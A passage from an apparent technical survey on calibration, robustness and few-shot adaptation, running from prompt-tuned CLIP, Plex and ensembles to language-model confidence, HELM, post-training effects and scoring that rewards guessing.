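The linear probes were better calibrated but less accurate, although neither difference is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Hesse and colleagues mark differences as notable from p < 0.2, a threshold that about two of their nine measures would meet by chance. Fine-tuning clearly raised accuracy and two kinds of robustness. The fine-tuned networks had higher calibration error than the supervised ones, but the difference was not significant even at 0.2, so there is only weak evidence that fine-tuning worsens calibration.

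The rise in out-of-domain robustness from 0.58 to 0.73 does not necessarily contradict Kumar and colleagues, who compared fine-tuning with a probe on the same pretrained features. Hesse and colleagues compared fine-tuned networks with networks that had a different and usually smaller pretraining set, which could explain the improvement by itself. The difference between the two columns also does not measure the effect of fine-tuning, because the columns cover different models. The supervised networks alone had a calibration error of 0.0047 in one column and 0.0034 in the other.

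### Classes seen in tuning and classes left out

Vision-language models raise a further problem because a user can add new classes by typing their names. After prompt tuning on 16 photographs from each of a set of "base" classes, the model must also classify images from "new" classes, for which it received no photographs. A tuned model can become badly overconfident on new classes, as the large errors of CoOp and MaPLe showed.

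*Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and Wei, 2024) explains why CoOp, a prompt-tuning method, makes a model more confident even on new classes, which it was not tuned on. Prompt tuning changes the features of the class descriptions but not those of the images. To fit the labelled photographs, CoOp pushes the descriptions of the base classes apart so that the right one stands out. All the descriptions share the adjustable part of the prompt, so those of the new classes move apart too. This widens the gap between the highest class score and the others, which raises confidence on both base and new classes. Accuracy also rises on the base classes, but it hardly changes on the new ones.

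A related method, KgCoOp, penalises descriptions that move far from their original positions. This keeps confidence near its old level while accuracy on the base classes improves, so the model becomes underconfident on those classes. For example, if the original CLIP has 70% accuracy and 70% confidence on both groups, and tuning raises accuracy on the base classes to 82% while confidence stays near 70%, the model is underconfident on them by about 12 percentage points.

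| | Accuracy | Confidence with CoOp | Confidence with KgCoOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base classes | 82% | 82% | 70% |
| New classes | 70% | 82% | 70% |

Each method's confidence is right for one group and 12 points off for the other. Wang, Li and Wei avoid this trade-off by restricting only descriptions outside the base classes. From WordNet, a database of over 150,000 English words, they select nouns that are close in meaning to the base classes but not among them. During tuning, they penalise any change in the descriptions of these nouns. Adding this penalty to CoOp lowered ECE by an average of 8.09 points over 11 datasets without reducing accuracy. The improved version used the same labelled photographs, so much of CoOp's overconfidence came from how it was trained.

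Ordinary temperature scaling can worsen calibration. In *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tuned CLIP on ImageNet with the ProDA method and fitted a temperature on the base classes.

| ECE | Base classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP before tuning | 3.58% | 2.09% |
| After tuning | 4.82% | 1.59% |
| After tuning and temperature scaling | 1.94% | 3.90% |

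Tuning had left the model underconfident on the base classes, so the fitted temperature raised its confidence. The same temperature raised its confidence on the new classes too, where calibration had needed little correction. A developer who checked only the base classes would have concluded that calibration had improved.

The paper's solution gives each new class its own temperature, based on how far tuning has moved its description from those of the base classes. For each class it computes

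γ = exp(−d_after) / exp(−d_before)

where d is the average distance to the nearest base-class descriptions, and multiplies the class scores by γ whenever the model predicts that class. If the distance grows from 0.5 to 0.9, γ is 0.67. A gap of 4 between two classes then shrinks to 2.7, and a confidence of 98% falls to 94%. The method needs no photographs of the new classes, only their names, and it lowered CoOp's ECE by 6.84 points on average.

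Researchers agree that tuning tends to cause overconfidence on new classes, but their findings on base classes differ. Wang, Li and Wei found CoOp well calibrated on base classes, while the earlier paper and *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* report underconfidence as the general pattern. Calibration on base classes probably depends on the dataset and the tuning method. Researchers are still proposing solutions, such as *M-PFT* (2026), which measures calibration separately on base and new classes for both CLIP and SigLIP.

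### Adapting without labels

A network can also adapt while in use, from the unlabelled images it receives, which is called *test-time adaptation*. One well-known method for CLIP, test-time prompt tuning (TPT), makes several altered copies of each new image and adjusts the prompt to lower the entropy of the average prediction over the copies. The idea is that a correct prediction should stay the same when the image is cropped or similarly altered.

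According to *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026), TPT improves accuracy but leaves a high calibration error. Its training objective makes this likely. With two classes, let g be the gap between their scores and p the probability of the first class. The slope of the entropy H is

dH/dg = −g p(1 − p)

Lowering the entropy moves g further from zero, whether g is positive or negative. Confidence therefore rises even when the answer is wrong, because the calculation uses no labels. Averaging over the copies can still correct some answers, which would explain the gain in accuracy, but the increase in confidence need not match that gain.

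The remedies use the original CLIP as a reference because its predictions are fairly well calibrated. An earlier method, SaLS, limits how confident the adapted model can become by keeping its class scores within the range of the original ones. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* uses temperature scaling for the same purpose.

Another option is to adapt only the uncertainty estimate, as the estimator for CLIP by Zhou, Jiang and colleagues does. As images arrive, it updates an average for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. CLIP itself stays fixed, so its answers cannot get worse. However, the averages can become less accurate because the estimator uses its own predictions to assign each image to classes. If it classified a long run of coyotes as dogs, its average for dogs would shift towards coyotes, and later coyotes would look more like typical dogs.

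### Which costs can a better procedure remove?

Much of the damage from adaptation is not inherent in learning from little data, because other procedures avoid it with the same labels and the same pretrained network. Fitting the output layer first added 9.6 points under shift in Kumar and colleagues' tests, averaging the weights added 8.3 points for CLIP, and the penalty on nouns outside the base classes removed 8.09 points of CoOp's calibration error.

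Other errors remain however the network is adapted. Suppose pretraining had set b₂ to 0.5 instead of 1 in the example with photographs and drawings. A linear probe would then give the drawing an output of 1, and fine-tuning would give it 0.63, but the correct output would still be 2. Training on photographs could not correct this, because b₂ has no effect on the outputs for photographs. The developer would need labelled drawings or a better pretrained network.

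The same limit applies to confidence. The methods that protect calibration on new classes mostly keep the model close to the original CLIP, which helps only if the original was well calibrated on those classes. For images unlike anything in CLIP's pretraining data, such as scans from a new medical device, these methods could preserve an existing calibration error. Checking for such an error would require labeled images from the new source.

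The choice of pretrained network can reduce how much the network has to learn during fine-tuning. Among the 100 networks that Naganuma and colleagues fine-tuned, larger networks and those pretrained on more data generally had higher accuracy and lower ECE on shifted data. The VGG and MLP-Mixer families were exceptions. In the texture test, the Qwen3.5 model that had been adapted to other tasks classified 58.3% of the images correctly. An unadapted version with about twice as many weights classified 64.8% correctly.

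## Can one method meet all three requirements?

Plex is the most direct attempt to meet all three requirements with one network. It starts from a large pretrained Transformer, turns part of it into a low-compute substitute for an ensemble, and replaces the last layer with one that represents uncertainty explicitly. According to Tran and Lakshminarayanan, these ideas had already worked very well in networks trained from scratch on datasets the size of ImageNet. It was less clear how much they would add after pretraining on far more data.

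### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of M separately trained networks of the same design:

p(y|x) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(y|x)

Averaging helps when the networks make different errors. Suppose two networks give the right answer, "dog", probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and "cat" the rest. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. The averaged probability is 0.7, with a Brier score of 0.18. The improvement of 0.08 equals the variance of the two predictions, summed over both classes, and the same holds for any ensemble:

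average Brier score of the members − Brier score of the ensemble = variance of the members' predictions

An ensemble therefore never scores worse than its members do on average, though it can score worse than its best member, as it does here. However, an ensemble of four copies of the largest Plex image network would have 1.3 billion weights instead of 325 million, and would take four times the computation to train and use.

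### BatchEnsemble

BatchEnsemble cuts this cost by letting all the members share one weight matrix W. Member i multiplies it, entry by entry, by a matrix built from two short lists of numbers, r_i and s_i:

W_i = W ∘ (r_i s_iᵀ)

In a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, W has 10,000 weights. A deep ensemble of four needs 40,000, while BatchEnsemble needs 10,000 + 4 × (100 + 100) = 10,800. Plex normally uses BatchEnsemble only in the last two of the network's 12 or 24 blocks, so the earlier blocks run once for all members.

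The saving limits how much the members can differ. Each member can rescale all the weights from one input or all the weights to one output, but it cannot change one weight on its own. For example, if a layer has two inputs, two outputs and four weights of 1, a member can double both weights that lead to the first output, but it cannot double only one of the four.

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. It compared BatchEnsemble with a single network, a deep ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout, the dropout method from the comparison by Ovadia and colleagues.

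| Method | ECE, ordinary images | Accuracy, heavily corrupted images | ECE, heavily corrupted images | AUROC, house numbers as unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.034 | 55.8% | 0.323 | 0.893 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.032 | 54.7% | 0.308 | 0.888 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 57.5% | 0.206 | 0.924 |

BatchEnsemble was almost indistinguishable from the single network. On the corrupted images, disagreement between members made up about 30% of the deep ensemble's total entropy but only 2% of BatchEnsemble's. In a separate test on handwritten digits, the BatchEnsemble members had almost identical weights and almost always gave the same answer.

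Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small fraction of the weights that a deep ensemble can. This is weak evidence on its own, since that fraction could still contain enough good and varied networks. Their experiments are more convincing, but they used one small design and short training. The original BatchEnsemble paper had reported better results with wider, deeper networks trained for much longer, and Zamyatin and colleagues attribute much of that gain to the extra capacity. The same could be true of Plex. BatchEnsemble might improve Plex's networks without making the ensemble members disagree where they should.

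### Two replacements for the last layer

The *Gaussian-process layer* raises uncertainty for inputs whose features lie far from those of the training data. It first converts the network's features h(x) into φ(x) = cos(Ah(x) + b), where A and b are random numbers that stay fixed. It then gives each class score a normal distribution with mean φ(x)ᵀβ, where training fits β, and variance

var(x) = φ(x)ᵀ (I + ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(x)

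Here Φ holds the values of φ for the training examples, one example per row. Suppose φ has two entries and equals (1, 0) for all 99 training examples. A new image with the same values gets a variance of 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01, while one with φ = (0, 1) gets a variance of 1. Averaging the softmax over a wider spread of scores generally pulls the probabilities towards an even split. Extreme features can raise the class scores without limit in an ordinary last layer, but not here, because cosines never exceed 1.

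None of this helps if the network represents an unfamiliar object like a familiar one, as the ResNet-18 did when it represented dogs like cats. The original method, SNGP, therefore also limited how much the earlier layers could distort distances between inputs. Tran and colleagues dropped this limit because they found that pretrained features already reflect differences in meaning well enough.

The *heteroscedastic layer* models label noise that varies between inputs. It also gives the class scores a normal distribution, but the network learns the spread from the labels. If the average score for Shih Tzu is 4 higher than for Lhasa Apso, the confidence would normally be 98%. But if similar dogs had conflicting labels in training, the layer may learn a standard deviation of 8 for this gap, which lowers the confidence to about 69%. The layer also learns which class scores vary together. Describing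 this in full for 1,000 classes would take a matrix of a million entries for each image, so the layer uses a compact approximation.

The Gaussian-process layer thus addresses model uncertainty, and the heteroscedastic layer addresses data uncertainty.

### What to change before fine-tuning

Tran and colleagues tested whether each change needs to be present during pretraining. On ImageNet, BatchEnsemble did better on all three measures they compared when used in both pretraining and fine-tuning than in fine-tuning alone. The two special last layers worked about as well when added only in fine-tuning.

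A likely reason is that fine-tuning always begins with a new last layer, so what the old layer learned is kept only in the features below it. The heteroscedastic layer improved predictions on JFT during pretraining, but after fine-tuning, networks pretrained with an ordinary last layer did as well or better on every dataset.

The image version of Plex therefore uses BatchEnsemble in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and adds the heteroscedastic layer in fine-tuning. The text version starts from the public T5 network because repeating the pretraining would have needed too much computation. It adds BatchEnsemble and a Gaussian-process layer only in fine-tuning, so it lacks the pretraining change that worked best for images.

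### What each part adds

To separate the effects of these parts, Tran and colleagues ranked variants of their networks on 139 image metrics and 54 text metrics. Every modification had a better average rank than the unmodified image network. BatchEnsemble with the heteroscedastic layer ranked first for images, and BatchEnsemble with the Gaussian process ranked first for text. Average ranks don't measure the size of the gains, though, because a lead of 0.001 can raise a network's rank as much as a lead of 0.1.

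The individual scores are more informative. One of the harder image tests asks a network that knows CIFAR-100 to recognise CIFAR-10 images as unknown.

| Image network | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Large, unmodified | 0.929 |
| Large, Gaussian-process layer in fine-tuning | 0.927 |
| Large, heteroscedastic layer in fine-tuning | 0.948 |
| Large, BatchEnsemble in both stages | 0.940 |
| Large, deep ensemble | 0.946 |
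| Plex, large | 0.954 |
| Plex, medium | 0.906 |
| Plex, small | 0.864 |

On this test, the full set of modifications added 0.025, while going from the small to the large network added 0.090. But the large network takes about 16 times the computation of the small one, and the modifications take very little, so they were worth using here. They are not always so effective; their gain on ImageNet against Places365 was tiny.

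In the text networks, the benefit depends on network size as well as the task. The table shows generalisation scores (higher is better) for the unmodified network and for Plex.

| Text test | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.924 → 0.913 | 0.938 → 0.948 | 0.963 → 0.965 |
| Sentence pairs with misleading overlap (HANS) | 0.648 → 0.590 | 0.749 → 0.788 | 0.817 → 0.803 |
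| Rare requests to an assistant | 0.878 → 0.851 | 0.866 → 0.873 | 0.843 → 0.871 |
| Toxic comments on news sites | 0.810 → 0.807 | 0.820 → 0.816 | 0.823 → 0.816 |

The modifications made the small network worse on all four tests. They improved the base network on three tests, but clearly improved the large network on only one. On HANS, size made far more difference than the modifications did. But on the rare requests, the unmodified network got worse as it grew, and Plex recovered most of the loss. The differences in the bottom row are small enough to be due to chance, but none favours Plex.

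### One large network or four smaller ones

Deep ensembles improved steadily as Tran and colleagues added members. However, each step up in network size, from small to medium or from medium to large, takes about as much computation as an ensemble of four networks of the original size, and the larger single network usually performed better than the ensemble.

Ensembles also lose much of their advantage when their members share the same pretraining. In another comparison, Tran and colleagues built four-member ensembles in two ways.

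| Image networks | Robust generalisation | Uncertainty | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 91.13 | 92.71 | 84.65 |
| Four, fine-tuned from one pretrained network | 91.41 | 92.83 | – |
| Four, each pretrained separately | 91.99 | 93.44 | 87.59 |

Sharing the pretraining kept about a third of the gain in robust generalisation and a sixth of the gain in uncertainty. The shared-pretraining ensemble has no adaptation score because it exists only after fine-tuning. Most of the measured benefit therefore required repeating pretraining, the stage that uses the most compute. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) explains that networks starting from the same pretrained weights tend to settle in the same region of low loss, so they are not diverse enough for averaging their predictions to help much. The same closeness makes it possible to average their weights into one network.

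The benefit of more pretraining data depended on training length. In the 10-shot tests on ImageNet, models pretrained on 4 billion JFT images scored 0.6 points higher than those pretrained on 300 million after one million training steps, and 1.6 points higher after four million. Training for another four million steps on the smaller set brought no further gain.

Hesse and colleagues found a similar benefit in networks that other researchers had trained. Networks trained on the larger ImageNet-21K did better than those trained on standard ImageNet on nearly every measure, especially accuracy, robustness to corruption and calibration. However, adversarial robustness fell among Transformers.

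### Tests that Plex does not win

The largest Plex networks set new records on many datasets, but simpler or more expensive methods did better on several tasks.

For *label uncertainty*, only a deep ensemble beat Plex on ImageNet ReaL-H. Plex did less well on CIFAR-10H, perhaps because the easy CIFAR-10 images have too few conflicting labels. The heteroscedastic layer can learn about noise only from such labels.

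For *toxic comments*, Monte Carlo dropout was better than Plex at every size. With the large network and comments from news sites, it scored 0.837 and Plex scored 0.816. Tran and colleagues suggest that when labels are noisy and very unbalanced, a method has to capture uncertainty inside the network as well as in its last layer, for example by perturbing the intermediate layers as BatchEnsemble does. Their own results fit this poorly, because BatchEnsemble used alone had the lowest generalisation scores on both sets of shifted comments among the eight methods they compared at the base size.

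On the retina scans, the heteroscedastic layer alone did at least as well as Plex. Each score below is the accuracy averaged over all the shares of scans that a network might withhold. All three networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

| Retina test | Unmodified | Heteroscedastic layer only | Plex |
|---|---|---|---|
| American scans | 96.2% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Indian scans | 89.5% | 91.2% | 90.4% |
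| Milder disease, as in training | 96.3% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| More severe disease | 94.4% | 96.9% | 96.9% |

BatchEnsemble therefore added nothing on these tests and may have done some harm. On the milder cases, the unmodified network was best.

The last example is *near-scope intent detection*, in which a voice assistant must detect requests it cannot handle within a familiar area, such as an unsupported banking request. At the base size, the AUROC was 0.877 for the unmodified network, 0.890 for Plex, 0.909 for BatchEnsemble alone and 0.917 for Monte Carlo dropout. Plex, which adds the Gaussian process to BatchEnsemble, therefore did worse than BatchEnsemble alone, although the Gaussian process alone did slightly better than the unmodified network. Among the large networks, however, Plex had the best detection score, an average of AUROC and a related measure, at 0.781 against 0.733 for Monte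 Carlo dropout.

These results make it hard to recommend one method for every case. The best last layer differs between images and text, and the best method for a task can change with the network's size.

### Do the special layers matter, or mainly scale?

A sceptic could attribute most of Plex's performance to its large pretrained Transformer. The comparisons of model size support this reading, as does the correlation between pretraining loss and most later scores. The few-shot results also support it, because accuracy varied by only 1 to 2 points between the modifications and depended more on size and pretraining data. The modifications noticeably improved results on the rare groups in semantically partitioned CIFAR, but a baseline without large-scale pretraining was much further behind.

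The evidence that the special layers help is strongest for calibration. They lowered the image networks' ECE on shifted data by about 3 percentage points. For text, the base-size Plex was better calibrated on average than the unmodified large network, which has more than three times as many weights. The layers also helped on retina scans, a task for which training on web images is poor preparation.

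The two readings are compatible if scale mainly improves the features and the modifications mainly improve the probabilities that the network computes from them. A developer who can run a larger pretrained network should probably start with one, then test a new last layer, which adds little computation and needs no new pretraining. The evidence for BatchEnsemble is less useful to most developers because BatchEnsemble's advantage on image tasks depended on using it during pretraining.

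### Are ensembles more than a way to improve accuracy?

A similar dispute concerns deep ensembles. Researchers had often credited the ensembles' good results under shift to the diversity of their members, on the theory that the members disagree more about unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue that a better single network can provide the same benefits.

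Abe and colleagues first found that ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images than on ordinary ones, but each member was also less certain about the shifted images. When they compared ordinary and shifted images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, the disagreement was nearly the same. They therefore advise caution in treating disagreement as a measure of missing knowledge. In an example where they could do exact Bayesian inference, disagreement still rose on unfamiliar data after this correction, so a deep ensemble is a biased approximation to a Bayesian model.

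They then compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network that had almost the same Brier score. Both improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on a newer reproduction of it.

Finally, they used Taori and colleagues' effective-robustness test, which plots accuracy on shifted data against accuracy on clean data. Ensembles and single networks followed nearly the same line, with fitted coefficients that differed by at most 1%. Ensembles also had no advantage in log-likelihood or Brier score under shift over single networks with equal scores on clean data. Ensembles of mixed designs, Monte Carlo dropout and BatchEnsemble gave no extra robustness either.

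Abe and colleagues claim that each score under shift follows from the same score on ordinary data, not that accuracy explains every score. The CIFAR-10 tests of Zamyatin and colleagues do not contradict this. A deep ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout were about equally accurate on corrupted images, but the ensemble's negative log-likelihood was much better (1.68 against 2.05). The ensemble's negative log-likelihood was also better on ordinary images (0.15 against 0.21).

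The 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues seems to conflict with this finding, since a wider single network did not provide the benefits of an ensemble. Both findings can be true if the wider network was still worse than the ensemble on ordinary images. Abe and colleagues say that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward, and they still regard ensembling as a dependable way to improve a network.

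A stronger objection is that their tests cover predictions for only one input at a time. In the Neural Testbed of Osband and colleagues, the ordinary ensemble fits the sceptical view, but the ensemble with random prior functions made much better joint predictions, which cover several inputs at once. So some ensembles offer something that a larger ordinary network may not, at least on those artificial problems.

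### Methods since Plex

No other method has replaced Plex as a single way to meet all three requirements. Deep ensembles are still used where networks are small enough to train several times. For example, *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) trains several convolutional networks separately to tell real astronomical detections from false ones, and uses the spread of their probabilities as the measure of uncertainty.

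For large pretrained networks, newer methods share almost all weights between ensemble members. A *shallow ensemble* duplicates only the last layer. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (2026) uses 16, 32 or 64 such layers on a pretrained model that predicts the energy of groups of atoms, then calibrates the spread of their predictions. Giving the largest Plex image network 16 last layers for ImageNet would add about 15 million weights, less than 5% of the network. But all the members receive the same features, so their predictions are likely to be similar for an unfamiliar object whose features look ordinary.

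*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) proposes a different compromise, an ensemble whose members differ in their singular values, which set how strongly a weight matrix acts along each of its main directions. The paper compares this method with deep ensembles on CIFAR-100, starting from random weights and from two pretrained networks, DINOv1 and the stronger DINOv2. With good pretrained features, the singular value ensemble improved the most and beat every alternative, including the deep ensemble. BatchEnsemble's poor results came from networks trained from scratch, so sharing weights may work better when the shared features are already good. But the two methods also differ, so this comparison cannot confirm that.

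The table compares the resources each method needs. The entries on variational inference, last-layer Laplace and temperature scaling are based on a 2026 review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. Last-layer Laplace fits a normal distribution to the last layer's weights after training.

| Method | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of M networks | M times the training, memory and computation | Members differ too little if they share pretraining |
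| BatchEnsemble | A few per cent more weights in a large layer | Members may be almost identical |
| Shallow ensemble | One small layer per member | Ignores uncertainty about the features |
| Last-layer Laplace | No retraining | Ignores uncertainty about the features |
| Variational inference | Twice the weights | Does worse than ensembles under shift |
| Temperature scaling | Almost none | Improves calibration only on familiar data |

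Methods that change only the last layer or the temperature can improve a network's probabilities, but they do not change its features. They therefore cannot provide the features it needs to learn a new task from a few examples. Those features still depend mostly on how the network was pretrained.

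## How do the requirements apply to language models and agents?

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. To write an answer, a program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. At each step the model is still a classifier, with tens of thousands of tokens as its classes. The probability of a whole answer y_1, …, y_n to a prompt x is a product:

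p(y|x) = p(y_1|x) × p(y_2|x, y_1) × … × p(y_n|x, y_1, …, y_{n−1})

An agent is a program that lets a language model take actions, such as searching the web or changing a booking, and feeds the results back to the model as text.

### Confidence without a list of classes

The product above is the probability of one wording. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and writes "Canberra" 40% of the time, "It is Canberra" 30% of the time and "Sydney" 30% of the time. No wording has a probability above 40%, but the two wordings that answer Canberra have a total probability of 70%. An image classifier does not have this problem because each class has a single label.

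For multiple-choice questions, researchers can compare the probabilities of the option letters. For free text, they can sample several answers and count how many agree in meaning, or ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Fedorova and colleagues instead show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and divide the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

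The other requirements need similar translation.

| Requirement | Typical test of an image classifier | Typical test of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Confidence in the top class | Token probabilities, stated confidence or agreement between samples |
| Selective prediction | Withhold the least certain images | Let the model answer "I don't know" |
| Covariate shift | Corrupted photographs, drawings | Typing errors, rewording, a new subject area |
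| Subpopulation shift | Rare breeds | A less common dialect |
| Semantic shift | Classes absent from training | Events after the end of training |
| Few-shot learning | Train on a few labelled images | Put a few worked examples in the prompt |

In-distribution and out-of-distribution data also become hard to tell apart. For a fine-tuned classifier, the fine-tuning data define what is in-distribution. A prompted language model may have no training set for the task, and most developers of leading models do not disclose what they trained on, so a tester often cannot tell whether a question is new to the model. Questions about events after training are the clearest examples of new questions, but an agent with web access can look up the answers.

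### Accuracy, calibration and robustness in HELM

HELM was an early benchmark that scored several of these requirements together. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 16 core tasks, including question answering, summarisation and the detection of toxic comments. They measured accuracy, calibration, robustness and four other qualities wherever they could, and gave all the models the same prompts, each with five examples.

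The relation between accuracy and calibration depended on the task. More accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, but better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Studies of image classifiers also disagree about whether more accurate models are better or worse calibrated.

Accuracy and robustness correlated strongly on every task. This is partly because robustness was measured as a model's worst-case accuracy over altered versions of each input, such as versions with typing errors. A model that does badly on the original inputs can hardly do well on the worst versions. Some accurate models still did much worse on the altered inputs. TNLG v2, a 530-billion-weight model from Microsoft and Nvidia, had the third-highest accuracy on questions about stories, at 72.6%, but its worst-case accuracy was only 38.9%.

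Worst-case accuracy can also make a weak model look fragile. On toxic comments that mention Black people, Meta's OPT fell from 51.3% accuracy to 8.8% worst-case accuracy. But 51.3% is close to chance for a yes-or-no question, and a model that guessed separately for each of three versions of a comment would get all three right only 12.5% of the time. OPT's low worst-case score may therefore be due as much to a lack of skill at the task as to the alterations.

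OPT also provides an example of subpopulation shift in text. It predicted tweets in White English better than tweets in African American English, with average negative log-likelihoods of 1.51 and 2.11 bits per byte, respectively.

Liang and colleagues found that a model's loss on the Pile, a large public collection of text, poorly predicted its accuracy on the tasks, whereas pretraining loss predicted most later scores in the Plex experiments. Only some of the models Liang and colleagues tested had trained on the Pile, so the models' losses were not directly comparable, while the Plex networks mostly shared their pretraining data.

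### Learning from examples in the prompt

Examples in a prompt leave the model's weights unchanged, so they cannot distort its features as fine-tuning can. But a language model processes the examples in sequence, so its predictions can change with their order, unlike those of a linear probe fitted to the same examples. Five examples can be ordered in 120 ways.

Liang and colleagues found that every model was sensitive to the format of the prompt and to the choice and number of examples in it, on all tasks and all measures, including calibration. In an extreme case, OPT scored 79.1% on HellaSwag when it rated each option in a separate prompt without examples, and 30.2% when one prompt listed all the options after five examples. This comparison changes both the format and the number of examples, so it does not show which caused the drop.

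Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, traced part of the problem in GPT-3 to a bias towards labels that appeared often in the examples or near the end of the prompt. They measured this bias by replacing the input with a meaningless one, such as "N/A", and then corrected for it. Suppose the model gives "positive" 70% and "negative" 30% for "N/A", and 60% and 40% for a real review. Dividing each probability for the review by the one for "N/A" and rescaling gives 39% and 61%, so the answer changes to "negative".

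Hanlin Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, found that adding examples to the prompt first made calibration worse, and improved it only once there were enough of them. A developer who adds two or three examples to raise accuracy should therefore check calibration again.

### What post-training does to confidence

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model on answers that people or automatic checks have rated. In HELM, the two strongest models with this kind of training did especially well on accuracy, robustness and fairness, but Liang and colleagues do not list calibration among the training's benefits.

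The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) shows that post-training worsened the model's calibration. On part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 in the pretrained model to 0.074 after post-training.

A simple example shows why this can happen. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and each is right that often. The model earns one point for a right answer. If it samples from these probabilities, it scores 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46 on average. If it always chooses the first option, it averages 0.60. Training for reward alone therefore pushes the first option's probability towards 100%, although that option is still right only 60% of the time. Developers usually limit how far post-training can move a model from its starting point, which reduces the effect.

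A different reward can protect calibration. Damani and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), have the model state a confidence q with its answer and subtract the squared error of q from the reward:

reward = a − (q − a)²

Here a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated probability q equals p, and this maximum is p². The model can therefore increase its expected reward both by finding answers that are more likely to be right and by stating their probability correctly.

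Evidence on calibration from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. *Beyond Hallucinations* (Salla, Saravanan and Kota, 2026) cites three papers from 2025 as evidence that fine-tuning and post-training can still harm calibration. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* covers 15 agents that state their confidence after finishing a task. Their ECE ranges from 0.07 for the best-calibrated agent to 0.64 for the worst. The worst-calibrated agent completed only 16.7% of its tasks, so its average confidence must have been about 80% if it was overconfident throughout.

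*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the paper behind the tracker, reports that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. But all the agents were still severely overconfident on simulated customer-service tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on a set of general assistant tasks. The paper suggests that better post-training explains the improvement, but the models' developers keep their methods secret and there were no pretrained versions to compare. The results therefore do not contradict the GPT-4 finding, which concerned token probabilities before and after post-training.

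### Scores that reward guessing

A language model can avoid an error by saying "I don't know", but most tests give no credit for this. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such scoring encourages models to invent answers.

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns zero, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining however small p is. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions, all correctly, and abstains on the rest. Another gives the same 60 answers and guesses on the other 40, getting 10 right. The second model scores higher, 70 points to 60, even though it gave 30 wrong answers and the first gave none.

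Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in their instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Answering is then worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points on average, which is positive only when p > t. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point, so the cautious model wins by 60 points to 40. With t = 0.9, it costs nine points.

The calculation shows what the scoring rewards, but not how many of the answers that current models make up result from it. Kalai and colleagues also argue that pretraining alone produces errors, for instance about facts that appear only once in the training text. Penalties for wrong answers work only if a model can estimate p well enough to compare it with t, so abstention still depends on good uncertainty estimates.

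### Reliability predictors on new questions

A developer can use labelled answers to correct a model's poor confidence estimates, but the correction may fail on other questions. Fedorova and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two multiple-choice sets (MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro) and two short-answer sets (TriviaQA and PopQA). They started from the "True" or "False" probabilities and corrected them by multicalibration on groups of answers. The answers in each group shared either a topic or a feature of the model's written reasoning, such as expressing uncertainty.

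They then froze each predictor and applied it to the other three question sets. The table gives the Brier scores (lower is better) of the predictors that used both kinds of group. The last row is calculated from the model's accuracy on each set.

| Labels used for correction | Tested on MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.112 | 0.147 | 0.190 | 0.259 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.119 | 0.139 | 0.176 | 0.204 |
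| TriviaQA | 0.130 | 0.168 | 0.163 | 0.169 |
| PopQA | 0.269 | 0.337 | 0.212 | 0.109 |
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Always predict the average accuracy | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |

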